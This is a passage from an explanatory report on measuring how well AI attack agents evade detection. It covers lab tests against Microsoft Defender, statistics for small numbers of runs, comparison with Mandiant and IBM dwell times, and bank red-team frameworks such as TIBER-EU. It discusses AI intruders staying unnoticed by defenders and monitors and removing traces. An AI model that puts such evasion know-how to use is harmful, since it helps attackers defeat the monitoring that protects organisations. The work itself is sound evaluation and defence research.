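In early trials, alerts from previous tests stayed open in Defender and raised the machines' risk level. The automatic layer then disrupted later tests by cutting off user accounts, isolating machines and stopping NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials before they could produce records. Several tests in a row returned almost no data. A simple alert count could have made NodeZero look very quiet in those tests, even though the data was missing because Defender was reacting to NodeZero's activity in earlier ones.

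Restoring the machines from a snapshot isn't enough to prevent this, because some of the leftover information is in Microsoft's cloud. Prinos and Brush developed a longer procedure:

1. Before an experiment, their software checks that the machines are reachable, that Defender is working on them, that the login credentials are valid and that no other attack is running. An unreachable machine or an expired credential stops the experiment. A raised risk level or an old alert only causes a warning.
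2. The software gives all machines the same baseline settings and runs a first attack to measure the starting state.
3. After the experiment, it removes the settings the agent chose, closes open alerts and incidents, ends the isolation of machines and resets their risk levels.
4. A person restores any blocked user accounts by hand, because Microsoft offers no way for software to do so.

In a stealth test, a raised risk level should stop the experiment too, because it changes how the product reacts. Prinos and Brush also switched off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, which Microsoft can update at any time. Switching it off removes one source of variation but makes the defence weaker than a customer would normally have.

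Defender's behaviour varied widely between runs. In the baseline test of 18 May 2026, its automatic layer blocked connections from suspect accounts 111 times. Two days later, with the same lab and settings, it blocked them 991 times, and the log included kinds of blocking that hadn't appeared before. Prinos and Brush attribute this to changes in the product. But they had not yet introduced the full cleanup between runs, so leftover alerts may have contributed. NodeZero also varies its attacks somewhat from run to run.

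A comparison from after the cleanup began is more convincing. In its last experiment, the Cisco model decided only to leave one protection switched off, so the settings were effectively the same as in the baseline test. Blocked connections still rose from 71 to 924. Either the cleanup missed something, or the product or the attacker varied a lot without any change in settings.

The automatic layer also concentrated on the account NodeZero used for its first foothold. It left other accounts alone, including administrators' accounts, so a different starting account might have led to very different counts. The rules the AI agents had chosen accounted for less than 2 per cent of all blocks. A score based on blocks would therefore mostly have measured an automatic system whose decisions outsiders can't inspect.

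### Matching attack steps to alerts

A score also depends on how the evaluator decides which alerts belong to the attack. Prinos and Brush labelled each NodeZero action with its ATT&CK technique. Their software then looked for Defender events on the same machine within a time window, allowing for delays and differences between clocks. It also collected logs directly from the Windows machines, because some events never reached Defender's central database.

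The width of the window can determine the result. Two of the rules the agents switched on, one against stealing credentials and one against running commands remotely, never recorded a block within 60 seconds of a matching attack. The median gap was between 8 and 24 minutes. Because of the hourly limit described earlier, Defender also records only the time of the first such event, so a later attack can seem to have no alert. A 60-second window makes such rules look useless, while a half-hour window may credit them with alerts caused by ordinary programs. The automatic layer's events have times accurate to the second, so an evaluator may need a different window for each kind of event.

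NodeZero's own log showed 15 actions that something had apparently stopped, and Defender had a matching record within five minutes for 13 of them. Prinos and Brush conclude that Defender failed to record 13 per cent of its interventions. With only 15 cases, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 40 per cent.

### Dividing up the variation

An evaluator can estimate how much each source of variation matters by changing the sources in a planned way. Suppose one agent attempts two scenarios against two detection stacks, with two runs of each combination. The table shows invented times to detection in minutes.

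| | Stack 1 | Stack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 40, 80 | 80, 120 |
| Scenario B | 50, 90 | 170, 210 |

A simple model treats each time as a sum:

time = overall mean + scenario effect + stack effect + combination effect + run effect.

The combination effect captures anything special about a pair. Stack 2 takes 40 minutes longer than stack 1 in scenario A but 120 minutes longer in scenario B, perhaps because it lacks a rule that matters only in B. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

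σ² = σ²(scenario) + σ²(stack) + σ²(combination) + σ²(run).

The two runs in every cell differ by 40 minutes, which gives a run variance of 40²/2 = 800. The stacks' averages are 65 and 145 minutes, which gives a variance of 80²/2 = 3,200. Subtracting the part due to the combination and run effects leaves 2,400 for the stack itself. The same method gives the other two values.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
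|---|---|---|
| Detection stack | 2,400 | 49% |
| Combination of scenario and stack | 1,200 | 25% |
| Run | 800 | 16% |
| Scenario | 450 | 9% |

Eight runs are far too few for reliable estimates, but the calculation is the same for a larger test. The calculation needs a crossed design, in which the agent attempts every scenario against every stack. If the agent had attempted scenario A only against stack 1 and scenario B only against stack 2, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the scenario or the stack caused the difference in scores.

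Each combination also needs more than one run. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how question wording affects models' scores, used one run per combination and notes that it can't estimate run-to-run variation separately. The single runs in *Synthetic APTs* have the same limitation.

The decomposition also shows where more runs would help. If the evaluator averages over I scenarios, J stacks and K runs of each combination, the variance of the average is

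σ²(scenario)/I + σ²(stack)/J + σ²(combination)/(IJ) + σ²(run)/(IJK).

With the invented figures, 50 runs against one stack (five scenarios, ten runs each) give a standard error of 52 minutes. Doubling the runs per scenario leaves it at 52 minutes, but spreading the original 50 runs over five stacks, with two runs of each scenario on each stack, cuts it to 25. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applied this kind of decomposition to scores for 54 models and similarly suggests that better benchmarks and repeated tasks may improve reliability more than adding models with few results.

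Averaging isn't always sensible, though. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, such as between runs, from the effects of fixed choices, such as the scoring method. Averaging more runs reduces random variation but not the effect of a fixed choice, so researchers should report how the result depends on that choice. A detection product is usually a fixed choice. An organisation that uses one product learns little from an agent's average across five products, so evaluators should publish the result for each one.

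The evaluator can include the alert reader in the same design by giving identical alerts to several people or models. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts, and on average only 34 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. Those texts weren't security alerts. StealthBench's judges agreed much more closely, though they had specific rubrics.

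Runs in which the agent barely tried can inflate the variance between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) records whether each run was a genuine attempt, then measures variation only among genuine attempts. In a stealth test, this would avoid mistaking an agent that stalled early for one that was sometimes quiet.

Testing every combination of the six sources of variation would take too many runs. Even five sources with two versions each make 32 combinations, or 320 runs if each combination is run ten times. Nyberg and colleagues randomised the conditions instead. Before each of 134 episodes, their software randomly chose whether to include simulated users, which of two attacker configurations to use and which of three machines to remove. Each type of defender had about 30 episodes. This design can estimate each factor's average effect, but it has too few episodes to show what happens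 in any one combination.

### What ten runs can show

Suppose a defender detects none of ten runs. If the true detection rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest rate that still gives it a 5 per cent chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26.

If defenders detect an agent in none of ten independent runs, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on its detection rate is 26 per cent. An agent that defenders catch in one run out of four would still get through ten runs unnoticed about 6 per cent of the time.

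If the defender detects some but not all of the runs, the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower and an upper limit for the true detection rate. There is a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing at least that many detections if the true rate is at the lower limit, and the same chance of seeing that many or fewer if it is at the upper limit. For 3 detections in 10 runs, the interval is roughly 7 to 65 per cent.

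| Runs | Upper bound if none are detected | Interval if 30% are detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 7–65% |
| 30 | 10% | 15–49% |
| 100 | 3% | 21–40% |

An evaluator who wants to show a detection rate below 5 per cent needs 59 runs without a detection, and 299 to show a rate below 1 per cent. The usual formula, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does not work here because with no detections in ten runs it gives an interval of zero to zero. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of code-writing tests, cites earlier work showing that such intervals fail on small benchmarks.

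Comparing two agents is even harder, because a difference between their scores can be due to chance. Suppose one agent is detected in none of its ten runs and another in three of ten. If both had the same true detection rate, three detections in 20 runs would all fall on one agent about 21 per cent of the time.

These intervals cover only chance variation between independent runs of the same test. Runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, so they say less about new scenarios than their number suggests. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect,

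1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between scenarios. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* measured values of ρ between 0.59 and 0.95. If ρ were 0.6 for intrusions, ten runs of each of five scenarios would have a design effect of 6.4. The 50 runs would then say about as much about new scenarios as eight independent runs would.

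Repeating a test on the same sessions can make a result look more precise than it is. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested detectors on 2,299 sessions of agents browsing websites, and the detectors missed none in any of ten repetitions. The study counts this as 22,990 predictions and gives a lower limit of 99.984 per cent for the detection rate. But the sessions were the same each time, and counting each one once lowers the limit to 99.84 per cent, which makes the possible miss rate ten times as high. Similarly, an evaluator who shows the logs of one intrusion to ten analysts learns about the analysts but still has only one run of the agent.

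### Frozen rules or live products?

An evaluator who wants repeatable results can use a fixed version of an open rule set. A standard Sigma rule checks each log record independently, so the same record always gives the same result. Anyone with the logs and the rules can recalculate the alerts years later.

Keeping one version matters because open rules change too. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to Sigma's main collection. To reduce false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which specifies when a rule shouldn't raise an alert. They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An agent tested against a later version could therefore trigger fewer alerts with the same behaviour. In April 2026 the maintainers also relabelled the whole collection to match the new version of ATT&CK, so alert counts by tactic from before and after that change aren't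 comparable.

Frozen rules are less realistic than a live product. A rule that checks one record at a time can't detect that two hundred failed logins belong together, although since 2024 Sigma has also supported rules that link several records. Applying rules to recorded logs also can't show how the agent would have responded if a defender had blocked it.

A live commercial product can block the agent and link events across machines, as it would for a customer. But the vendor may change it between runs, and outsiders cannot restore the earlier version. Testers can remove some of the variation by switching off blocking. They did this for AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection ManageEngine 2026* (2026) so that they could assess every attack step consistently. Prinos and Brush warn that disabling the automatic response may not reflect how companies use the product.

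Frozen rules are better for comparing two agents, or successive versions of one, because any difference in alerts must then come from the runs. A live product gives a better idea of what an agent could do to a real organisation, but the result will become outdated. An evaluator can get both benefits by letting a commercial product watch the runs while separate software records the raw logs, then applying frozen rules to those logs. If the product blocks the agent, however, the logs will reflect that.

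Tests on live products also need a check for drift. Prinos and Brush ran a baseline attack before each pair of experiments but found that one baseline may no longer be representative several tests later. Running an identical scripted attack before and after every batch would work better, since a script doesn't vary its route. If the alerts it triggers change, the product or its stored state has probably changed. The evaluator should also run the agents in random order so that drift doesn't affect only one of them.

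### What others need to repeat a test

| Part of the test | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, temperature and other settings, prompts, tools, surrounding software, time and token limits |
| Scenario | Machines and their starting state, the agent's first account, simulated users, the objective |
| Detection product | Name, version and dates of use; whether it could block; which automatic and cloud functions were on |
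| Rules and settings | Rule-set version, exclusions, throttling and every setting changed from the default |
| State | Reset steps, open alerts and risk levels at the start of each run, results of the baseline attacks |
| Alert reader | Training and instructions for people; model version and prompt for language models |
| Matching | Data sources, time windows and the definition of detection |
| Runs | Planned, completed and excluded runs for each combination, their order, and the result of each |

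Settings need particular care because there are so many possible combinations. Microsoft's baseline for Defender alone has more than 100 settings, which would allow over 10³⁰ combinations even if each could only be on or off. Prinos and Brush point out that MITRE's public results don't disclose which settings vendors changed to improve their scores, so customers can't reproduce those scores.

Some owners of live networks won't publish such details, since a list of what a defender fails to notice would also help attackers. They could give the full record to an independent evaluator and publish a shorter version.

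The raw logs are worth keeping because descriptions of a test can be wrong. Erdem meant to use a temperature of 0.3 for all four models, but a later check of the code showed that Claude had run at 1.0. An early draft of the study also reported that Claude had refused 42 per cent of the time. Erdem then checked the logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers.

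## Can laboratory detection times be compared with industry dwell times?

The median time to first detection in the enterprise runs of *Synthetic APTs* was 49 minutes. The latest median dwell time in real break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, is 14 days, about 411 times as long. The two medians start and stop at different events and cover very different sets of attacks, so the gap does not show that AI agents are far easier to catch than human intruders, or that AI defenders are far quicker than human ones.

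### Mandiant's fourteen days

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before detection. The table shows how the median dwell time has changed. The last column appears to combine intrusions reported by outsiders, such as the police, with those announced by the attackers themselves.

| Year | All cases (days) | Found by the victim's staff | Reported by anyone else |
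|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

In 2025, the victim's own staff discovered 52 per cent of the intrusions, after a median of 9 days. Outsiders reported another 34 per cent, after a median of 26 days. Victims learned of the remaining 14 per cent from the attacker, typically through a ransom note, after a median of 7 days.

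When an attacker reveals an intrusion with a ransom note, the dwell time depends on when the attacker chooses to send it, so it is weak evidence of how well the attacker could hide. Ransomware accounted for 13 per cent of the 2025 investigations, with a median dwell time of 9 days. The attacker revealed the intrusion in 44 per cent of these cases, after a median of 5 days. When the victim's own staff found the intruder, the median was 12 days. Faster ransomware attacks therefore lower the median dwell time even if defenders don't detect intrusions any sooner.

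For non-ransomware cases, Mandiant gives a distribution but no median. Victims learned of 40.5 per cent within a week and 59.2 per cent within 30 days, so the median lies between 8 and 30 days. About 13 per cent stayed hidden for more than six months, compared with 4 per cent of ransomware cases. The ransomware figures probably rest on few investigations, because the published percentages fit a total of 27 cases or a multiple of 27. If there were 54, for example, outsiders would have reported only eight.

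The median was far longer, at 122 days, for both espionage cases and cases of North Korean IT workers, who get themselves hired under false identities. Much of such a worker's dwell time is the time they spend employed. Yet the shorter edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to these two groups.

### Other clocks

The mean time to identify a breach is much longer in IBM's annual survey of data breaches, at 183 days, followed by 64 days to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The survey covers 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

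The "breakout time" published by the security firm CrowdStrike is at the other extreme. In the industry, the term usually means the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another. A press item, *IBM Data Reveals Economic Ceiling of Traditional Cybersecurity Approaches*, cites an average of 29 minutes for attacks in 2025, from CrowdStrike's 2026 report, but doesn't define the term.

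Mandiant also times the hand-off when one criminal group breaks in and a second takes over. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Automation probably explains many of the short times, since the first group can install the second group's software directly (SecurityWeek, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026).

| Measure | Latest figure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
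|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first detection in *Synthetic APTs*, enterprise range | Median 49 minutes | Agent's first action | Defender notices the attack |
| Dwell time, Mandiant | Median 14 days | Attacker enters, as far as investigators can tell | Victim's staff find the intrusion or somebody tells them |
| Time to identify, IBM | Mean 183 days | Breach | Organisation identifies it |
| Breakout time, CrowdStrike | Mean 29 minutes | Intruder's first access | Intruder reaches another machine |
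| Hand-off time, Mandiant | Median 22 seconds | First group's access | Second group's access |

The last two measure only the attacker's speed. An intruder who breaks out in 29 minutes may remain undetected for a year or may have already triggered an alert on the first machine. These measures could help compare how fast agents and people work, but not how well either avoids detection.

IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 look contradictory, but a mean and a median can differ this much on the same data. Mandiant's 2025 cases had the following dwell times:

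| Dwell time | Share of cases | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 61.6% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 88.3% |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 93.9% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The mean would be about 45 days if every case had the shortest dwell time in its row, and about 188 days if every case had the longest and those in the last row lasted just over five years. So the mean for Mandiant's clients is at least three times their median, and it could be close to IBM's. The two companies may also count different kinds of incident, but the difference between a median and a mean could alone explain most of the gap between their figures.

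### Reconstructing the start

An evaluator can read the start time of a laboratory run from a log. Mandiant's investigators usually arrive after an intrusion is discovered and work backwards to the earliest sign of the intruder. If that sign is a login with a stolen password, there may have been earlier activity that left no record, so the dwell time they calculate can be too short.

This problem is worst for the longest intrusions. Kutscher says that intruders using a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM remained for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. The program runs on network devices with little storage and no EDR, which leaves investigators little to examine. Mandiant adds that some attackers clear logs and disguise changes to files. An intruder that destroys evidence of its first months can shorten its recorded dwell time.

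When one group breaks in and hands over to another, the start of the dwell time also depends on how it is defined. For ransomware, Mandiant says its data on malicious software excludes the first group's break-in. If its dwell times exclude it too, they begin at the hand-off. This makes little difference when the hand-off takes 22 seconds, but it could have shortened the measured dwell times by hours or days in earlier years.

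Mandiant's cases also come only from organisations that learned of an intrusion and wanted outside help. An organisation that stops an intruder within minutes rarely needs investigators. A real attack that ended as quickly as the one on the water utility's workstations in CISA's exercise would probably not appear in Mandiant's statistics. Leaving out such cases makes the published median too long.

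### The intrusions nobody finds

A larger omission may be the intrusions that nobody ever discovers. Suppose defenders find 50 of 100 intrusions, with a median dwell time of 10 days, and never find the rest. An investigator who sees only the discovered intrusions would report a median of 10 days. But the defenders found only 25 of the 100 within 10 days, and they reached half of the total only with their slowest discovery. If that discovery took 400 days, the median over all 100 intrusions is 400 days. If they had found only 49, the median would be undefined.

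If defenders eventually find a fraction f of intrusions, the median detection time across all intrusions is the time by which they have made a fraction 0.5/f of their discoveries. Applying this to Mandiant's distribution shows how much the median depends on f, assuming that Mandiant's cases are typical of discovered intrusions.

| Share ever found (f) | Fraction of discoveries needed | Median over all intrusions |
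|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 14 days |
| 90% | 56% | 14 to 30 days |
| 75% | 67% | 1 to 6 months |
| 55% | 91% | 6 months to 1 year |
| 50% | 100% | The slowest discovery, more than 5 years |
| Less than 50% | – | None |

Nobody knows f, and it surely differs between ransomware gangs, which have to reveal themselves to get paid, and spies. IBM's survey also omits undetected breaches, because an organisation can't report a breach it doesn't know about. In a laboratory, by contrast, the evaluator launches every attack and can count those the defender missed. Leaving undetected runs out of a laboratory median would make it look more like an industry figure, but would discard the information about missed attacks that is the laboratory's main advantage.

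### Why minutes don't scale to days

Even a perfect record of real intrusions would differ from a set of laboratory runs in several ways.

| | Typical laboratory run | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Known | Reconstructed |
| Time limit | Hours | None |
| Ordinary activity | Little | A working organisation |
| Defender | Expects an attack | Usually has no warning |
| Attacker's pace | Continuous, with several agents at once if needed | People stop to sleep, wait or work on other targets |
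| Who may notice | The test's defenders | Staff, customers, police, security firms, AI companies |

Most of these differences make laboratory detection faster. The shortest period Mandiant reports is a week or less, and a week is about 30 times as long as a 330-minute session, so readers can't tell from its figures what share of real intruders victims noticed in the first 330 minutes.

Laboratory detection times can't be converted to industry dwell times with a single factor, because some routes to detection depend on the calendar rather than on what the attacker does. If an agent works 144 times as fast as a person, such a conversion would treat an hour of its time as six days of a person's. But a company may review its logs every month however fast the attacker works, or the police may find stolen files on a server they have seized. Anthropic discovered the campaign of September 2025 by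 monitoring its own service, not the victims' networks.

Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the intruder, and events unrelated to the number of actions add a detection rate of 0.02 a day. Suppose also that a person takes 20 actions a day and an agent takes 2,880. If the rates are constant, the median time undetected is ln 2 divided by the total detection rate.

| | Person | Agent |
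|---|---|---|
| Detection rate from actions, per day | 0.02 | 2.88 |
| Detection rate from passing time, per day | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total rate, per day | 0.04 | 2.90 |
| Median time undetected | 17 days | 5.7 hours |

Multiplying the agent's 5.7 hours by 144 gives 34 days, twice the correct figure for the person. The error also varies between organisations. If the calendar-related rate at another organisation were 0.10 a day, the person's median would fall to about 6 days, while the agent's would fall by less than ten minutes. The result of a laboratory test lasting a few hours would be almost the same for both organisations, so it can't be used to work out the missing factor.

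### What a rate per action can repair

Measuring the probability of detection per action removes part of the problem. The evaluator divides the number of first detections by the number of actions that agents took while still undetected. In the example, this gives about 1 detection per 1,000 actions for the agent, however fast its hardware is. The estimate can also combine runs of different lengths.

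For the person, however, the same calculation gives 2 per 1,000, because half of the detections came from the passage of time. A reader might wrongly conclude that the person was twice as careless per action. To avoid this, an evaluator has to record what caused each detection and count only those that the attacker's actions caused.

Pace can also change the probability that each action is detected. A rule that triggers on ten failed logins within two minutes will catch an agent that makes them in two seconds but miss a person who makes one a day. The probability of detection per action therefore depends on the attacker's pace, the detection stack and the level of background activity, and dividing by the number of actions does not correct for any of these.

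A probability per milestone is the chance that a defender detects the intruder between one milestone and the next, given no earlier detection. It depends less on how the evaluator counts commands. If the chances for five milestones are 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, an intruder gets past all five unnoticed with probability 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 43 per cent. An evaluator can compare people and agents at each stage, even if one group takes hours and the other days, and see, for instance, whether agents are as quiet as people while stealing passwords but noisier when they move between machines.

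Industry reports contain no figures comparable to either probability. They cover only attacks that somebody discovered, so they can't be used to estimate the chance of getting through a stage unnoticed, and investigators can't count actions that left no record.

Industry reports can show how often intruders behave in certain ways. Mandiant found attempts to remove traces in 24.8 per cent of its 2025 investigations, and obscured files or information in 27.2 per cent. Balassone and colleagues saw no agent remove its traces in 20 runs. If agents did this as often as Mandiant's intruders, and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing no removal in 20 runs would be about 0.3 per cent. The agents therefore probably cleaned up less than real intruders do, at least with that model and those tools. The real difference could be larger, because an intruder who removes traces well enough also removes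 the evidence of the removal.

### Humans and agents on the same range

A sounder comparison would have human red teamers and AI agents attack copies of the same range, protected by the same detection stack. Both would start with the same account, information and objective. Simulated users would provide background activity, and the defenders wouldn't know whether they faced a human or an AI. The human testers should keep their usual scripts, because real intruders use automation too. The time limit should be long enough for the slower group, and the evaluator should record actions and milestones as well as elapsed time.

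An evaluator can start every agent run with a clean memory, but human testers remember the layout of a network they have attacked before. Each tester can therefore attempt each scenario only once. The same limit applies to human defenders, who will recognise an attack they have already seen. The evaluator needs many testers, or many scenarios of similar difficulty, and should randomise the order.

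A good test therefore requires many hours of human work. Suppose that defenders detect 50 per cent of human runs and 30 per cent of agent runs. An evaluator would need about 93 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference. If each human run took 20 hours, AISI's estimate for its 32-step range, the human runs would take 1,860 hours, roughly a working year for one person. A smaller study could still reveal a very large difference, or show at which stage each group tends to get caught.

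None of the intrusion studies described so far did all of this. *Synthetic APTs* and ZERO-APT used only AI attackers, and the automated tools that Elgh compared with manual attacks weren't language models. CISA's two simultaneous assessments came close to the reverse, with similar attacks on different defenders. The defenders responded differently, which is a good reason to hold the defender constant when comparing attackers.

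Mandiant could help to provide comparable detection times for human and agent attacks. Its red teams already use AI-driven techniques, and it advises clients to measure how long their security staff take to detect simulated attacks. Running the same engagement once with people alone and once with an agent would produce a matched pair of results, though the second attack would need different defenders or a long delay. The red-team tests that regulators require of banks could supply more human baselines.

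### What the industry figures are good for

Industry figures are nevertheless the only large record of how real defenders perform. Mandiant's latest edition draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, and its series covers 15 years. The defenders in it had real budgets, distracted staff and old equipment, which are hard to imitate in a laboratory. An evaluator can use the record to check a range's assumptions. In 58.5 per cent of Mandiant's cases, the victims took more than a week to detect the intruder, so a range whose simulated defenders catch almost every intruder within an hour is probably too easy to defend.

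Trends in dwell time can be informative even if the levels are wrong. If investigators miss the same share of intrusions every year and the kinds of attack stay the same, a fall in the median still reflects quicker discovery. A change in who discovers intrusions can't fully explain the decline, because between 2015 and 2025 the median fell from 56 to 9 days for intrusions found by the victims' own staff and from 320 to 25 days for those found by anyone else.

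Some of that decline may still come from changes in the attacks. Ransomware shortens dwell times, as described earlier, and so does growth in the number of intrusions. Suppose defenders find half of all intrusions after a day and the other half after a year, and the number of intrusions doubles annually. Each year's discoveries then include two quick cases for every slow one, because the slow ones began a year earlier, when there were half as many intrusions. The median dwell time would be one day, even though half of all intrusions take a year to find.

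Year-to-year changes need more caution. The median for cases reported by anyone other than the victim's staff jumped from 11 to 25 days in 2025, even though the median for cases reported by outsiders was 26 days in both years and the median for those reported by attackers rose only from 5 to 7. The separate 2024 figures come from Kutscher's *M-Trends 2025* (2025). The combined median probably fell between the attackers' short times and the outsiders' long ones, where cases are sparse and a few can move it by weeks. IBM's figure is less erratic. Its mean time to identify and contain a breach rose by 2.5 per cent in 2026, the first increase after five years of improvement, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

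The 2025 data may serve as a baseline from before AI agents were common. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, but IBM's survey, which covers almost the same period, attributes a quarter of malicious incidents to AI-driven attacks, according to Alston & Bird. The two companies probably define AI involvement differently, since a person who uses a model to write a convincing email still has to carry out the intrusion. If later editions counted intrusions by autonomous agents separately, the most relevant trend would be the change in median dwell time for intrusions discovered by the victims' own staff, because that figure excludes cases in which the attacker chose when to reveal the intrusion.

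## What do red-team tests of banks show about measuring stealth?

In a threat-led penetration test, a hired red team attacks a financial firm's live systems for months, imitating particular kinds of attacker, while the firm's defenders don't know that a test is under way. The test has a known starting time, as a laboratory run does, but it takes place on a real network instead of an artificial one. When a real intrusion is investigated, investigators often can't tell when it began.

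UK regulators have used such tests since 2014 in a scheme called CBEST. In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years (European Central Bank (ECB), *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, 2025). The euro area's central banks revised TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for these tests, in early 2025 to match DORA's technical standards (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025).

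### From threat intelligence to attack

The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* (2024) and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describe similar procedures. The firm first appoints a small control group, the only staff who know about the test. In TIBER-EU, this group chooses the business services to test, subject to the authority's approval, while in CBEST the regulator identifies them. The group and the authority then agree on "flags", the objectives the red team tries to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter records in a particular system.

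An outside intelligence company then studies which attackers might target the firm and what they could find out about it, and writes scenarios that describe the attackers' aims and methods. TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios, which together must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One can be a "scenario-X", which need not follow a known attacker and may use techniques that the intelligence company expects attackers to use in future. The red team turns the scenarios into an attack plan. The team may combine several groups' methods and improvise when something fails, so the test doesn't exactly re-enact any one group's attacks.

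| Stage | CBEST (indicative) | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 6 weeks | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence and scenarios | 10 weeks | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | Part of the stages above and below | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | 14 weeks, including final planning and assessment | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and follow-up | 4 weeks | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's review |

Twelve weeks is about 370 times as long as a session in *Synthetic APTs*. It leaves time for slow detection methods, such as a monthly log review, and for an attacker to wait days between actions.

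### Keeping the test secret

In a TIBER-EU test, the defenders are all the firm's staff outside the control group and the relevant staff of its suppliers. Everyone involved uses a code name for the firm. CBEST also assesses the firm's threat-intelligence staff, but only after the attack, because earlier questions might reveal that a test was under way. The red team must tell the regulator if it suspects that the firm has warned its security staff. The official who oversees a TIBER-EU test can refuse to recognise the test if somebody has broken its secrecy.

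These precautions matter because a warning could by itself explain a quick detection. The AI defenders in *Synthetic APTs* knew an attacker was coming and had half an hour to prepare. A bank's analysts have to notice the red team among their ordinary alerts, with no particular reason to expect an attack that week.

But the secrecy limits what a test can measure. The control group includes people at the top of the firm's incident-reporting chain, who can stop the defenders from calling the police or warning other banks. So a test can't show how the firm's full response would have unfolded, and an evaluator who times the response should record when the control group stepped in.

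Detection doesn't necessarily end the test either. If a member of staff "irrevocably detects" the red team, in the framework's words, the control group proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. As a last resort, the red team and the defenders can work through the rest of the scenario together, which the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) calls "purple teaming". Time spent on this counts towards the 12 weeks, so the secret part of the attack can be shorter than the official duration.

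Only the first detection is a fair measure of how an unsuspecting defender performs, because defenders who have just found one intruder may look harder for the next. Under TIBER-EU, red teams should also consider the risk of detection when ordering scenarios. If they leave the scenarios most likely to be detected until last, the defenders' performance on different scenarios isn't directly comparable.

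### What each side records

The red team logs all its actions. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), its report includes a timeline, the methods that worked and failed, any techniques it used to stay hidden, and any help it received. The red team also judges whether the firm's detection was adequate and how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. A scenario may imitate a state's hackers even though an ordinary criminal with existing tools could have done the same damage.

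The defenders then write their own report, matching their actions to the red team's timeline. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), they should list the attack actions they detected, the tools that detected them and whether those tools blocked anything automatically. They should also describe what staff did to stop the attack and whom they informed. For actions they missed, they search their logs and explain the failure. For example, a machine might not have been connected to the monitoring system, or no rule might have covered the technique.

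The DORA standards legally require the blue team's test report to list the detected actions for each attack step, with the matching log entries, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Content of the blue team test report (Article 12(4))*, an unofficial copy of the law. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, also asks defenders in its *TIBER-NO Blue Team Test Report Guidance* to highlight steps that their systems detected without raising an alert. In that guidance, "detected" probably means only that a sensor recorded the step.

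An invented test shows what the two reports contain when combined.

| Time | Red team's log | Defenders' record |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 09:00 | Takes over an employee's workstation | Log entry, no alert |
| Day 12, 14:00 | Steals a password | Alert at 14:02, which nobody opened |
| Day 30, 09:00 | Receives an account on another server from the control group | None |
| Day 34, 09:00 | Logs in to the payment system | Alert at 09:01, incident ticket at 09:40, account blocked at 10:15 |

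The first alert came on day 12, but nobody recognised the intrusion until day 34, which was 33 days and 40 minutes after the red team's first action. The defenders took 40 minutes to recognise the login that gave the red team away, and another 35 to block it. Both the 40 minutes and the 33 days are correct, but the first alone would make the firm look excellent and the second alone would suggest that it hardly monitors its network, so a reader needs the timeline as well.

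The defenders write their report with the red team's account in front of them, so they already know what to look for in the logs. They would find the unopened alert of day 12 and might be tempted to list the password theft as detected. The ECB asks them to support their claims with evidence such as a ticket's number and creation time. A ticket from day 34 is better evidence of when the defenders recognised the intrusion than their memory of it two months later.

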